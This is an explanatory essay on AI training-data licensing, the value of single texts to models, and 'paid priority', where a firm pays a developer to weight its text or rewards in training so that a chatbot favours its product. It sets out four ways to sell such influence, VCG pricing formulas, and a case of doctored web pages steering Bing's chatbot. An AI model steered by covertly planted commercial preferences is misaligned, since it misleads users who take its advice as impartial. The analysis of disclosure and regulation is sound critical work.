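Some publishers have been paid through licensing deals, including the Associated Press, Germany's Axel Springer, Spain's Prisa Media and France's Le Monde. Most such deals go to companies of that size. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, while Google signs a few more and Amazon and Microsoft are trying marketplaces.

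OpenAI's Varun Shetty gave publishers a similar account of its choices, according to Press Gazette. The company looked at the countries where people used ChatGPT most, then sought a few trusted publishers in each before launching its search product there. That is a reason to license current news for search, but it is little evidence of how much OpenAI values the same articles as training data. A deal can cover both uses without pricing them separately.

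Digiday's *WTF is pay per 'demonstrated' value in AI content licensing?* describes four ways for publishers to charge. They can take a lump sum, a fee each time a crawler fetches a page, or a fee each time an AI uses their material to answer a question. The newest way is payment based on how much the material contributed to an answer and how much that answer was worth, much as music-royalty societies divide income among songwriters. A publisher would earn more from a question about investments than from a question about Pokémon. Microsoft has been working on such a scheme with a group of publishers, but Nikhil Kolar, a Microsoft vice-president, called the pricing "extremely complex".

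Payment per crawl is easier to run. Creative Commons' *Pay-To-Crawl* (2025) explains the usual steps. The crawler proves who operates it, often with a cryptographic signature. The website's rules then determine whether the crawler gets free access, must pay or is blocked. If it pays, the site delivers the page and records the transaction for billing. Cloudflare and the start-up TollBit run such systems.

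A developer pays a toll for visiting a page, regardless of how it uses the page afterwards. Suppose Brackwater charges one cent for its stove review. It would get the same cent whether the developer discarded the review as a near-copy or included it seven times in its training data. Toshit Panigrahi, TollBit's co-founder, told Digiday that a flat fee for crawling "does not work at all" because each piece of content has a different value. TollBit lets publishers vary the price by a page's age, location or keywords. Tolls depend on keeping out crawlers that don't pay, and Digiday found that publishers' blocking isn't very effective. Where blocking does work, indiscriminate tolls, like crawler traps, could also shut out researchers and educators, as Creative Commons warns.

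Really Simple Licensing, or RSL, is meant to spare publishers from bargaining individually with AI companies. It includes a free standard for posting licence terms on a website in a form crawlers can read, so owners can set conditions as well as say yes or no. Its other part, the RSL Collective, launched in September 2025 and plans to offer AI companies all its members' content under one licence at a single price. When the Reuters Institute reported on it in 2026, the collective had about 1,500 media members, including the Guardian, the Associated Press and Reddit, but the licence was not yet active. Digiday reports that the collective has hired Matt Lindsay, who runs a consultancy on pricing for publishers, to work out what to charge.

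Publishers gain limited leverage by refusing to sell to an AI company that already has a copy of their work, as Denmark shows. Almost the entire Danish news industry negotiates through one organization, so no Danish publisher has signed separately with OpenAI. The organization's chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google, the maker of Gemini, don't dispute having trained on Danish journalism but won't pay for it. The organization announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026.

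### What one book adds to a model

In 2023, Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and other authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) argued that language models need so much text that any single book makes a negligible difference. On this argument, a book's value as training data is too small to justify negotiating for it, so no market can form. One of Meta's expert witnesses put the effect of a single book at less than 0.06 percent on standard benchmarks, "no different from noise", according to a Vanity Fair article excerpted in jmason.ie's *This Is How Meta AI Staffers Deemed More Than 7 Million Books* (2025). The article likened this argument to an orchestra's board refusing to pay individual players.

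The figure deserves some caution. Nick Vincent, who writes a newsletter about bargaining over data, passes on a warning from the researcher Lucas Beyer that such results depend on model size, training length and choice of benchmark, and that scores vary between runs. Still, the basic claim is surely right. Even a long novel is a tiny fraction of Olmo 3's mix, and Brackwater's review would be about one five-billionth of it. Nobody would expect a mathematics score to fall without the review.

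Vincent's main objection concerns what Meta chose to measure. Let $V(S)$ be a model's score after training on a corpus $S$. The contribution of one book $i$, and of the whole collection of books $B$, are

$$\Delta_i = V(S) - V(S \setminus \{i\}), \qquad \Delta_B = V(S) - V(S \setminus B)$$

where $S \setminus B$ means the corpus with the books taken out. Books can largely stand in for one another, so $\Delta_i$ may be close to zero for every book even when $\Delta_B$ is large. Adding up the separate contributions would then badly understate what the books do together. Vincent argues that no technical test can determine the right group to measure, because that depends on which creators are able to bargain together. He would calculate values for whole firms or sectors, and probably not for individual people or books.

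Meta's conduct suggests that $\Delta_B$ was large. Judge Vince Chhabria reviewed the evidence in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2025). One Meta employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books". Books are long, consistent and generally well written, so they help models handle long passages of text. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Talks with publishers went badly, partly because authors usually hold the rights to license books for AI training and have no organization to do it for them. Meta dropped the effort after it found that a pirate library contained most of what certain publishers had to offer.

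Meta says the talks failed because publishers lacked the rights, had too few titles or wanted unrealistic sums. That may be true, and the ruling confirms the problem with rights. But because free copies were available, Meta must have been willing to pay less, however much the books were worth to it.

Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025, finding that its training on these authors' books was fair use, the American legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission. He rejected the authors' claim for lost licensing fees. Every copier deprives someone of a possible fee for that copying, he reasoned, so counting the fee as harm would be circular. He was just as sceptical of Meta's claim that a licensing market could never develop. If a single book is worth too little to negotiate over, he wrote, developers would presumably want to license many at once, and publishers could collect the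 rights from their authors. He said the ruling covered only these 13 authors, who had failed to present evidence that AI-written books would flood the market and reduce sales of theirs.

He also challenged the comparison between a model and a human reader, which another judge had used in the Anthropic case. Teaching children to write may lead to more competing books, he argued, but it doesn't let one person produce countless books with very little effort. That seems a good answer to the example of the engineer and the Rust blog, at least where the model competes with the people it learned from.

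Meta also explained why news archives and Reddit are easier to license than novels. A big newspaper owns decades of factual text and can sell it in one contract, and Reddit can supply a huge volume of varied conversation. The same amount of text from trade books might take thousands of separate negotiations. Poynter (2024), an American journalism institute, described a reported deal that valued Reddit's content at $60 million. Some people thought news should cost more because it is better, while others worried that price would depend more on quantity than quality.

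A single author has very little bargaining power. If one novelist refuses, the developer trains on another novel and sees no change in its model's scores. But being replaceable doesn't settle whether the novelist deserves payment, since an orchestra pays its violinists even though it could replace any one of them.

The same fact weakens Kelly's prediction much less, because benchmarks don't measure what an author would be paying for. They test things like mathematics, programming and general knowledge, not whether a model brings up Kelly's ideas when someone asks about the future of technology. A developer could find a book worthless as training data while its author would happily pay $500 to have it included. The difference between what the text is worth to the developer and to the company might be even larger for Brackwater. Its review adds nothing measurable to the model, but if the model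 came to recommend the stove to even a small share of the campers who asked, Brackwater could make far more from the review than it cost to write.

A sale can happen only if the author gains more from inclusion than the developer loses. The developer may lose almost nothing by including an honest page, but quite a lot by including one that makes the model worse. The author may gain little if the corpus already contains many similar texts. Another book on productivity would join thousands of others, and its influence, too small to show up on benchmarks, might also be too small for readers to notice. Nightshade needed relatively few pictures because any one subject is rare in the training data. If text works similarly, the only thorough history of a Norwegian lighthouse would be more likely to shape answers than one more guide to good habits.

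### Money one way, visibility the other

Some deals already give publishers both money and prominent display, which they would otherwise have to buy. In 2024 the trade magazine Adweek obtained a sales presentation for OpenAI's Preferred Publisher Program. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI thinks it knows what media is "high quality"*, the presentation offered selected publishers more prominent display in ChatGPT and money that depended partly on how many people saw their content. In return, OpenAI would get their current articles and archives, which it could use to train models. The Associated Press, Axel Springer, the Financial Times, Le Monde and Dotdash Meredith had joined. OpenAI said the document was outdated and contained mischaracterizations.

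The promised prominence consisted of links that appeared when a user hovered over a word, other links within the answer, and quotations from the publisher's articles, all leading back to the original source. These are features of search and display, and the reported terms did not give partners' archives extra weight in training. Adweek's sources said the programme was mainly about access to the latest articles. It was therefore not a sale of paid priority in the sense used here, although the same deal included both training and favourable treatment.

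A publisher in such a programme receives part of its payment as visibility. If it accepts less cash because the links will bring readers, it is in effect buying placement with the difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an archive is worth $5 million to OpenAI and the placement is worth $2 million to the publisher. The publisher might accept $3 million in cash and be no worse off than with $5 million and no placement. If the archive were worth only $1 million, the publisher might pay OpenAI $1 million for the same arrangement. The direction of payment could therefore reverse even if each side provided the same things.

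The Decoder objected that OpenAI alone would decide which outlets counted as high quality, by criteria it hadn't published. The outlets OpenAI passed over would also have the most reason to offer money. A large newspaper group can trade decades of reporting for better placement, but a small manufacturer with a 900-word review has nothing an AI company wants except money. If a company accepted that money, a person asking its model which stove to buy would need some way of knowing about the payment.

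## The case that paid influence on training is hidden advertising

People judge a claim differently when they know who paid for it. A camper who knew that Brackwater had paid a developer to train a model on its stove review seven times would probably discount the model's praise of the stove, which the camper would otherwise take for impartial advice. On the consumer-protection view, paid priority is therefore advertising, and a developer that doesn't disclose it is hiding an ad.

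Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, raised this worry with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He wrote to them on 22 January 2026, six days after OpenAI announced plans to test ads in ChatGPT.

### What Markey asked

In letters published by his office, Senator Markey warns that companies might "pay a model developer to train its chatbots more heavily on certain commercial content". The answers would then favour particular products, and users might never learn why. This is close to the sale that Kelly predicted, described here by its effect on users. Markey gives no example of such a sale, and much of each letter is about more familiar concerns about children, privacy and ads inside conversations.

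Three of his questions bear on training:

- Has the company made, or does it intend to make, "any commercial agreements, for advertising purposes, that would influence how" it trains its chatbot or what the chatbot recommends?
- "What disclosures will users receive" if a commercial deal influences an answer, and how will the company check that they work?
- Will the company promise not to make deals that influence training on commercial content and could steer users towards particular products "without clear disclosure"?

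Because the first question includes the words "for advertising purposes", a company could answer no by describing its deal as a licence. It could do this with a deal like OpenAI's reported Preferred Publisher Program, which gave publishers prominent display and gave OpenAI text it could train on. The last question would allow paid priority as long as the developer disclosed it clearly, so the objection there is to the secrecy rather than the payment.

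Senator Markey asked for answers by 12 February, but no company's reply appears to be public. His office mentioned the letters again, as part of a continuing demand for transparency, when it announced a later bill on children and chatbots. The lack of published replies is not evidence that anyone has made such a deal, because a senator's letter has no legal force and a company can answer it privately or ignore it.

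### What the companies promise

OpenAI has published the most about its ads. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out a principle of "answer independence", under which ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. The company says it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user, and that it keeps ads separate and labels them. OpenAI repeated the promise in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), when it began showing ads to some American adults in February. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reported that by the end of August the ads had reached 89 countries and were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

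The separation is technical as well as visual. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), a purpose-built language model interprets the conversation, and the system then runs an auction among advertisers. Search Engine Land reported that the model that writes the answer has no information about when an ad is present and can't refer to one unless the user asks about it. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says advertisers can't "shape, rank, or alter" ChatGPT's responses.

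None of these three OpenAI documents mentions training. The promise on the help page would rule out paid priority if taken literally, since extra weight in training is a way to shape responses. But it could also be read as covering only firms that buy ads through the ad system. In that case, the separate systems that OpenAI describes would not stop a stove maker from paying for inclusion in the training corpus, because the deal would not have to involve the ad system. OpenAI could clarify which reading is correct by answering Markey's question.

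Anthropic's promise is broader. *Claude is a space to think* says that users won't see sponsored links beside their conversations with Claude, and that Claude's responses won't be influenced by advertisers or include product placements users didn't ask for. Paid priority would break this promise because the promise covers the responses as well as the screen around them. Anthropic also argues that advertising would create incentives that conflict with the document that guides Claude's training. It says an assistant should help someone who mentions trouble sleeping find the cause, without also looking for a chance to make a sale. But Anthropic doesn't mention payment for training either, and it says it may revisit the policy and will explain why if it does.

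Google's position is harder to establish. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, surveyed the companies' official documents as of May 2026. Google placed ads above and below AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on its search pages, and in some countries within them. It sold these ads through its existing auctions. The survey found no official documentation of ads in the Gemini app. Markey's letters cite a report, which Google denied, that the company had told advertisers to expect ads there in 2026. Neither the survey nor the letters record a promise from Google about independent answers or about training.

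### Why training leaves nothing to label

A sponsored link is easy to label because the advertiser has bought a particular piece of text in a particular place. OpenAI's more conversational formats also show users where the advertiser's part begins. *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes the company's tests of "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that a business pays for and that a user reaches by clicking an ad. With paid priority, the developer takes the money months before anyone asks about stoves, and no single answer contains an ad that could be labeled.

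Qiu and Mei, who work at the University of Michigan, offer a definition that makes the difficulty precise. They define commercial influence as a change in the probability that the system recommends a product $x$:

$$P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\varnothing), u, c)$$

Here $u$ stands for the user's preferences and $c$ for the situation, such as the question asked. The first term is the probability with the commercial intervention $\pi$, and the second is the probability without it.

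Suppose that a model would recommend Brackwater's stove in 3 of every 100 conversations about small stoves, and that paid priority raises this to 5. Two of every five recommendations then exist because Brackwater paid, but nobody can tell which two, because all five may read alike. The user also cannot see what the payment displaced, which may have been a recommendation for a rival's better stove.

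The effect of paid training text is also much harder to measure than that of an ad the model reads before answering. The developer can remove the ad from the model's input and ask the question again. Measuring influence through the weights properly requires training a second model without the paid text, which could take weeks. Data attribution, which estimates the influence of particular training texts, may give a rougher estimate with fewer resources.

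Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence into four tiers, according to what it changes. Applied to stoves, they might look like this:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The product named | The model recommends Brackwater's stove |
| The framing | The model stresses low weight, where Brackwater does well, and says little about fuel use, where it does badly |
| The user's next step | The model suggests a comparison site that Brackwater owns |
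| The user's preferences | After months of such advice, the camper cares only about weight |

Only the first of these always leaves a brand name that a label can be placed beside. Qiu and Mei point out that when payment changes the framing, there is "no localized span to label". They also concede that research on the last three tiers is fragmentary.

Many users miss even the plainest form of hidden advertising, ads inserted into a chatbot's answers. In one experiment that Qiu and Mei cite, 49 percent of users failed to detect such ads. In another, persuasion by a language model nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored products. Both experiments tested how users respond to commercial content in a conversation, so they provide little evidence about whether a developer could produce that content by changing the training data.

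The remedies proposed for ads in a chatbot's answers mostly fail for ads trained into a model's weights. In *Advertising in AI systems*, Wu and Bao (2025) imagine a chatbot that fetches an advertiser's text as it would a web page, places it between special tags in the model's input, and records which source contributed to each word of the answer. With paid priority in training, the input would contain no tagged text, so the record would not show the advertiser's influence.

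Wu and Bao also suggest asking the same question under several invented user profiles, which should attract different ads, and keeping only what all the answers share. That might remove an ad aimed at hikers in Colorado. But a preference in the weights would tend to appear whatever the profile, so the method would keep it as part of the supposedly neutral answer. The method relies on Wu and Bao's explicit assumption that commercial biases "are not innate to a model's weights".

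They do describe one way such biases could get into the weights by accident. Developers train models on users' reactions to earlier answers. If those answers contained ads that the developer failed to mark, a model might in effect "forget" that the content was sponsored and keep favouring it. Deleting the ads from the records may instead teach the model to make things up, because users' replies would then refer to things that aren't there. OpenAI lowers this risk by separating ads from answers, but a user can still share an ad with ChatGPT and ask about it, which makes the ad part of the conversation. OpenAI's help page doesn't address whether it trains on those conversations.

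Paid influence on a model's weights can also outlast the contract. A search engine takes down a paid link when the advertiser stops paying, but a developer can't remove paid text from a finished model in the same way. If the developer has released the weights publicly, other people's copies may keep favoring the advertiser even after the developer replaces the model. Another developer's model could also pick up the preference if it were trained on example answers written by the paid-for model, even if that developer received no money and didn't know about the deal. Wu and Bao list the removal of sponsored content from a trained model as an unsolved problem. These concerns apply only if giving paid text extra weight in training creates a preference that survives post-training.

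### Paid inclusion in early search engines

Search engines once sold something close to paid priority. In July 2001 the American campaign group Commercial Alert complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, about seven search companies, including AltaVista, Microsoft and AOL Time Warner. The group's director, Gary Ruskin, accused them of choosing "crass commercialism over editorial integrity", Information Today reported. The following June, FTC staff (2002) replied with a letter that distinguished two products.

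*Paid placement* gave a page a higher position in the results. *Paid inclusion* added a page to the index, the pool of pages that an engine searches, when the engine might otherwise have missed it or added it later. A site could also pay for a faster review, more frequent crawler visits or the collection of its deeper pages. If Brackwater had existed then, it might have paid for weekly visits so that the page for each new stove reached the index quickly.

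The staff wanted a clear label on every paid placement, because users reasonably assumed that engines ranked results by relevance. They were more lenient about paid inclusion, because they thought it often helped consumers by adding sites to the index when it didn't distort the rankings. An engine that sold it should still explain, somewhere easy to find, how it chose sites and how payment affected the results. The staff thought none of the named companies that used paid inclusion did this adequately. If payment did distort the rankings, they wanted the engine to disclose that prominently.

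In a survey that the staff cited, 60 percent of American internet users hadn't heard that some search engines took fees to list sites more prominently. Once told, 80 percent said it was important for engines to disclose this. But 30 percent said they would be less likely to use an engine that clearly marked paid results, while 10 percent said they would be more likely to. An engine that disclosed its paid results therefore risked losing users to engines that didn't.

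The FTC took no formal action, and its staff stressed that they hadn't decided whether the practices were legal. AltaVista, Terra Lycos and AOL said that their disclosures were already adequate, according to WilmerHale's *Federal Trade Commission and Trademark Owners Call for Changes*. The FTC later said that many search engines had followed its guidance, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reported, but the agency repeated the guidance in new letters to search companies in 2013. A writer for the trade site Search Engine Land complained in *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance* that the industry had either largely forgotten the 2002 guidelines or was ignoring them.

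The staff were most lenient about paid inclusion, and there the comparison with training fails. A search engine that admits a page to its index still has to rank it, and can ignore the payment when it does. Training has no such second step, so paying for inclusion already buys some influence, and paying for extra copies buys more. A developer could not easily sell the harmless version of paid inclusion, in which payment gets a page considered and the page is then ranked on merit. The nearest equivalent would be a fee to have a page crawled and then put through the same filters as every other page.

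Search results also name the page and link to it. Someone who clicked on Brackwater's listing in 2002 knew whose claims they were reading, even if they didn't know that Brackwater had paid to be there. A chatbot trained on Brackwater's text could repeat the same claims without naming a source, and the user would see no list of alternatives.

The staff's request for a public explanation is easier to apply to language models than their request for labels, because it doesn't depend on tracing individual results. A developer could publish who paid, for which texts, and how much extra weight each text received.

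### Which rules would apply

The main American rules on deceptive advertising predate paid priority, but they are broad enough to cover it. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices, which include omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC (2015) applied this ban to ads that look like ordinary content, and considers it deceptive to imply that promotional material is independent, impartial or from anyone other than the advertiser. *FTC Provides Guidance on Native Advertising* explains that the misleading impression must also be "material", meaning roughly that it matters to people's decisions.

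FTC staff came closer to this case in a 2023 post about AI. They wrote that people should know if an AI product's response steers them towards a product "because of a commercial relationship". That wording doesn't depend on how the steering works, so it would cover paid influence on training as well as on display, though the post is guidance and not a rule.

In 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about the accuracy of AI answers. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, the proposal is based on AI companies' marketing, which presents their products as giving the best answers they can. Under the proposal, a company that encourages this belief while steering answers towards some other goal would violate Section 5. Ordinary model errors would be treated differently. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement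 Addressing AI Accuracy* reports that companies could reduce their liability through disclosure, but only if it was prominent enough to change what users expect. The FTC was partly concerned about state laws that might push companies to alter their answers, but its reasoning applies at least as well to a developer that takes money to favour a brand. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that the statement would be non-binding.

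OpenAI tells users that it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to them. If it secretly sold a stove maker extra weight in training, the FTC could compare that promise with the contract, and might not need to prove which answers had changed. Finding the contract would be harder. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* notes that users can't check whether OpenAI has tilted answers towards a product, because they have no access to its training data or fine-tuning.

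Other rules might apply to the paid text itself. Di Giacomo, in *FTC Rules on Native Ads, Endorsements and Reviews for Sellers*, lists guides that require paid endorsers to disclose their connection to a brand, and a rule on consumer reviews, in force since October 2024, that allows civil penalties for knowing violations. If Brackwater paid a developer to train on invented customer reviews, the reviews rule would be an obvious one to check first. It is much less clear that a chatbot trained on a brand's honest text counts as an endorser. Qiu and Mei also doubt whether FTC guidance or the European Union's Digital Services Act covers influence that builds up slowly over many conversations.

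### Whether disclosed payment could be better

Defenders of paid priority can reply that no training corpus is neutral. Even the Olmo 3 team, working for a non-profit, favoured some topics and websites over others. Commercial developers make similar choices in private for their own reasons. Qiu and Mei accept that a neutral baseline is hard to define because paid framing and a model's ordinary biases both work through emphasis and omission.

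That is true, but some interests are closer to users' than others. A developer that selects text to improve its model wants roughly what users want, which is good answers. Brackwater wants the model to recommend its stove whether or not the stove is good. Developers have conflicts of interest too, such as a wish to promote their own products, but that is a poor reason to add another by selling influence over training.

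A better defence compares disclosed payment with the covert manipulation that already goes on. Qiu and Mei cite research in which doctored web content made Bing's chatbot 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera. Unlike a firm that secretly doctors web pages, a firm that pays has to give the developer its name and text, and the developer can check the claims, refuse the false ones and publish the deal. Some payments might even improve answers. Wu and Bao consider scientific publishers that pay for AI research assistants to favour their journals, which might make the assistants more credible but could also worsen existing biases in which research people read and cite.

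But disclosed payment would not necessarily end covert influence, since a firm that buys extra weight can still plant text. Payment would also weaken the developer's reason to filter out promotional text, because a developer that sold weight would need that text to influence the model. Anthropic accepts that transparent or opt-in advertising might avoid some of its objections, but argues that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company's revenue targets depend on them.

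Advertisers may resist disclosure too. Qiu and Mei describe a study in which AI shopping agents penalised items labelled "Sponsored" and favoured items endorsed by the platform. If assistants increasingly shop on people's behalf, a label could reduce a brand's sales, and unlabelled influence would be worth more.

A law could require a notice whenever an answer names a brand that has paid for training. The developer would need only a list of payers, and wouldn't have to work out whether the payment caused the recommendation. In the invented example, the notice would appear on all five recommendations of Brackwater's stove, including the three that the model would have made anyway, much as a journalist declares a shareholding that may not have affected the article. The notice would have to stay for as long as the model remained in use, even after Brackwater stopped paying. It would not cover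 payments that influence which features an answer emphasizes. A trade association for makers of lightweight stoves could pay for text about the importance of low weight, and an answer that stressed low weight without naming a brand would carry no notice.

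## How paid priority in training could be built and priced

A law that made developers list who had paid to influence training would first have to define what counts as a purchase. A developer could sell at least four things. It could guarantee that a text enters the training corpus, show the text to the model more often, save it for the last part of pretraining, or give the buyer a say in which behavior is rewarded in post-training. Developers already have the tools to do all four. It would be harder to set a sensible price and to show the buyer that the payment had any effect.

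No public record shows anyone selling paid priority in training. In the agreements listed in *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*, the developer pays the content owner. For example, OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp $250 million over five years, and Apple paid Shutterstock $50 million. Training is also becoming less common in newer deals, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

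### What a developer could sell

The simplest product is guaranteed inclusion, where a buyer would pay for pages to skip the developer's filters. Filters for length, language, repetition and quality removed most of the documents that the Olmo 3 team started with. The developer would need a list of exempt pages and someone to read them. Training on those pages would cost almost nothing. Brackwater's stove review has about 1,200 tokens in a mix of 5.93 trillion. If the training run cost a hypothetical $10 million, one pass over the review would cost a fifth of a cent.

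Buying extra repetitions gives the buyer a larger share of the training text on a subject. The Olmo team's limit was seven appearances per web document. Suppose a stove maker buys seven copies of 10,000 pages, each as long as the review. That is 84 million tokens, and about 700 companies could buy as much before paid text filled 1 percent of the mix. Even so, one purchase could dominate a single topic. If all the other text about camping stoves came to 40 million tokens, the stove maker's pages would outweigh it two to one, and the model would learn about stoves mainly from a manufacturer.

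Placing the text late in training puts it in a much smaller pool. Olmo 3's midtraining stage used 100 billion tokens, so one copy of the review would make up a share about 59 times as large as in the main mix, though its effect might not grow in proportion. The developer gives up space it normally reserves for its best material, and any error in the paid text also makes up a larger share of the data. The contract would also have to specify the form of the text, since rewriting it as questions and answers could remove Brackwater's name.

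A buyer who pays for influence over post-training is buying a kind of answer and needn't supply any text. The developer could reward replies that recommend Brackwater's stove, or mark them as the better answer in preference pairs. This may be the most direct of the four routes, since earlier work reviewed in *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) found that even generic preference data can install preferences in a model. It is also the hardest to reconcile with the developer's own aims, since the developer would be training the model to be helpful and to favour a customer at the same time.

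A developer could post a price for each of these, such as $500 a copy, but those prices wouldn't reflect how much a purchase changes the model or who loses as a result.

### The nearest formal model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, worked out a price that does. They imagined several groups, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals in a city, sharing one model. The groups have the same core values but want slightly different things, and training a separate model for each would cost too much. So a provider fine-tunes an existing model for all of them together and charges each group once.

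Each group reports two things. One is a reward model, a function that gives every possible answer a score between 0 and 1. The other is the group's size. The provider then looks for the model $\theta$ that maximizes

$$\sum_i w_i v_i(\theta) - D(\theta, \theta_0)$$

Here $w_i$ is the size of group $i$, $v_i(\theta)$ is the average score that the group gives to the model's answers, and $D$ is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the starting model $\theta_0$. A common choice for the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each answer $x$:

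$$D = \lambda \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the provider resists change. With this penalty, the best model has a simple form. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, use it for an ad auction. With group sizes added, it becomes

$$p(x) \propto p_0(x) \exp\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i w_i r_i(x)\right)$$

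where $r_i(x)$ is the score that group $i$ gives to answer $x$. In other words, the provider takes the probability of each answer in the old model, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the groups' combined score, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

### Why free influence rewards exaggeration

If the provider charges nothing, groups do better by lying about their scores. Suppose a model can give only two answers, A and B, each with a probability of 50 percent before training, and the penalty weight is 1. The first group scores A at 1 and B at 0.6, and the second scores A at 0 and B at 1. If both groups report their scores truthfully, the trained model gives answer A 35.4 percent of the time, and the first group's average score is 0.74.

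Suppose the first group falsely reports that B is worthless to it. The two groups' reports then balance, and A stays at 50 percent. The first group's true average score rises to 0.80, while the second group's falls from 0.65 to 0.50. The total that the provider wanted to maximize, calculated from the true scores, drops from 1.34 to 1.30.

Sun and colleagues proved more generally that a group can gain by misreporting its scores whenever it scores every answer above zero and doesn't score them all equally, whatever the other groups report. A group whose scores are already 1 and 0 can't polarize them further, but it can still overstate its number of members.

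They also tried both kinds of lie on versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In one test, one group wanted a harmless assistant and the other a funny one. In another, two groups wanted different qualities in summaries of Reddit posts. When influence was free, a group gained by overstating its size, and also by playing down whatever the other group liked. To save computing, the team trained one model for each preference and chose among blends of them, so the experiment confirms the incentives but doesn't show what would happen in a full training run.

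### What each group pays

Sun and colleagues' remedy adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, a standard tool in auction theory, which charges each participant for the loss it imposes on everyone else. Let $W_{-i}$ be the total value to all groups other than $i$, minus the penalty, and let $\theta_{-i}$ be the model the provider would have trained without group $i$. The payment is

$$p_i = W_{-i}(\theta_{-i}) - W_{-i}(\theta)$$

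Another example uses the same two answers at 50 percent each, with a penalty weight of 1. This time, the first group values only A and the second group values only B, each at 1. Both groups have a size of 1.

1. **Without the first group**, the weights on A and B are 0.5 and $0.5e$. A falls to $1/(1+e)$, or 26.9 percent, and B rises to 73.1 percent. The second group's value is 0.731 and the penalty is 0.111, which leaves 0.620. This equals $\ln(0.5 + 0.5e)$.
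2. **With both groups**, the scores balance and A stays at 50 percent. The second group's value is 0.5, and there is no penalty because the model hasn't moved.
3. **The first group pays** the difference, $\ln(0.5 + 0.5e) - 0.5$, or about 0.12.

In return, the group raises A from 26.9 percent to 50 percent, a gain of about 0.23, or 0.11 after the payment. If it claimed to be twice its real size, A would rise to 73.1 percent, but the payment would rise to 0.46, leaving the group no better off than if it had not taken part.

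Under this rule, no group can gain by lying, whatever the others do, and no truthful group loses by taking part. Sun and colleagues showed that for common penalties, including KL, any other payment rule that makes honesty the best policy differs from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. Other researchers discourage lying by changing the training rule, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this approach involves a tradeoff between truthfulness and the quality of the final model.

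### Replacing the hospitals with stove makers

The paper does not discuss advertisers, so applying it to them is an extension. Suppose answer A recommends Brackwater's stove and answer B recommends a rival's. If one unit of value is worth $100,000, Brackwater would pay about $12,000 for an advantage worth about $23,000. Because no group's scores can exceed 1, the size $w_i$ would have to represent how much a company could earn rather than how many people share its view.

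Unlike the hospitals, which use the model they pay to shape, stove makers pay to shape a model that campers use. Campers report no scores in this version, so their interests count only through the penalty. That penalty depends only on distance from the old model, so it is the same whether the model moves ten points towards the better stove or the worse one.

The developer could add the campers as a group that pays nothing. Suppose they prefer the rival's stove and their preference gets the same weight as one company's. If the rival also buys priority, Brackwater's purchase would raise A from 11.9 percent to 26.9 percent, a gain of 15 points instead of 23, for a payment of 0.08. This protects campers only if the developer knows which stove they would prefer after trying both, which no camper reports.

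Competition has an odder result. The table gives Brackwater's value, after payment, in the version without campers.

| | Rival doesn't buy | Rival buys |
|---|---|---|
| Brackwater doesn't buy | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Brackwater buys | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Brackwater does better by buying priority whether or not its rival does, and the same is true for the rival. So both buy, and the model treats campers just as it did before. Each company is 0.12 worse off than if neither had bought, and the developer collects 0.24. Companies in this position would welcome a law banning the practice, much as two competing advertisers might welcome an agreement to stop advertising.

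The purchases cancel out only when the buyers are evenly matched. If a recommendation is worth three times as much to the rival as to Brackwater, A falls to 11.9 percent when both companies buy priority and to 4.7 percent when only the rival does. Small companies would be paying mainly to avoid disappearing from the model's recommendations.

### The cost of working out the price

Each buyer's payment depends on the model the developer would have trained without that buyer, so an exact calculation needs one extra training run for each participant. That might be tolerable for six hospitals, but OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of advertisers use ChatGPT's ad platform.

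Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can use versions of the model that it saved during training as stand-ins for the missing models. This requires no extra training, but it no longer strictly guarantees that buyers do best by being honest. The developer can instead run the extra trainings and stop them early, which keeps the guarantee. But a half-trained stand-in may serve the other groups worse than the finished model does, and the formula can then give a negative price, meaning the developer owes the buyer money.

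Even the full VCG calculation guarantees truthfulness only if the developer finds the exact best model. Soumalias and colleagues rejected VCG for their own auction because that isn't feasible for a real language model. Sun and colleagues show that if every reported score is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, a group can gain at most $2w_i\epsilon$ by lying, but this result also assumes that training finds the best model for the scores it receives.

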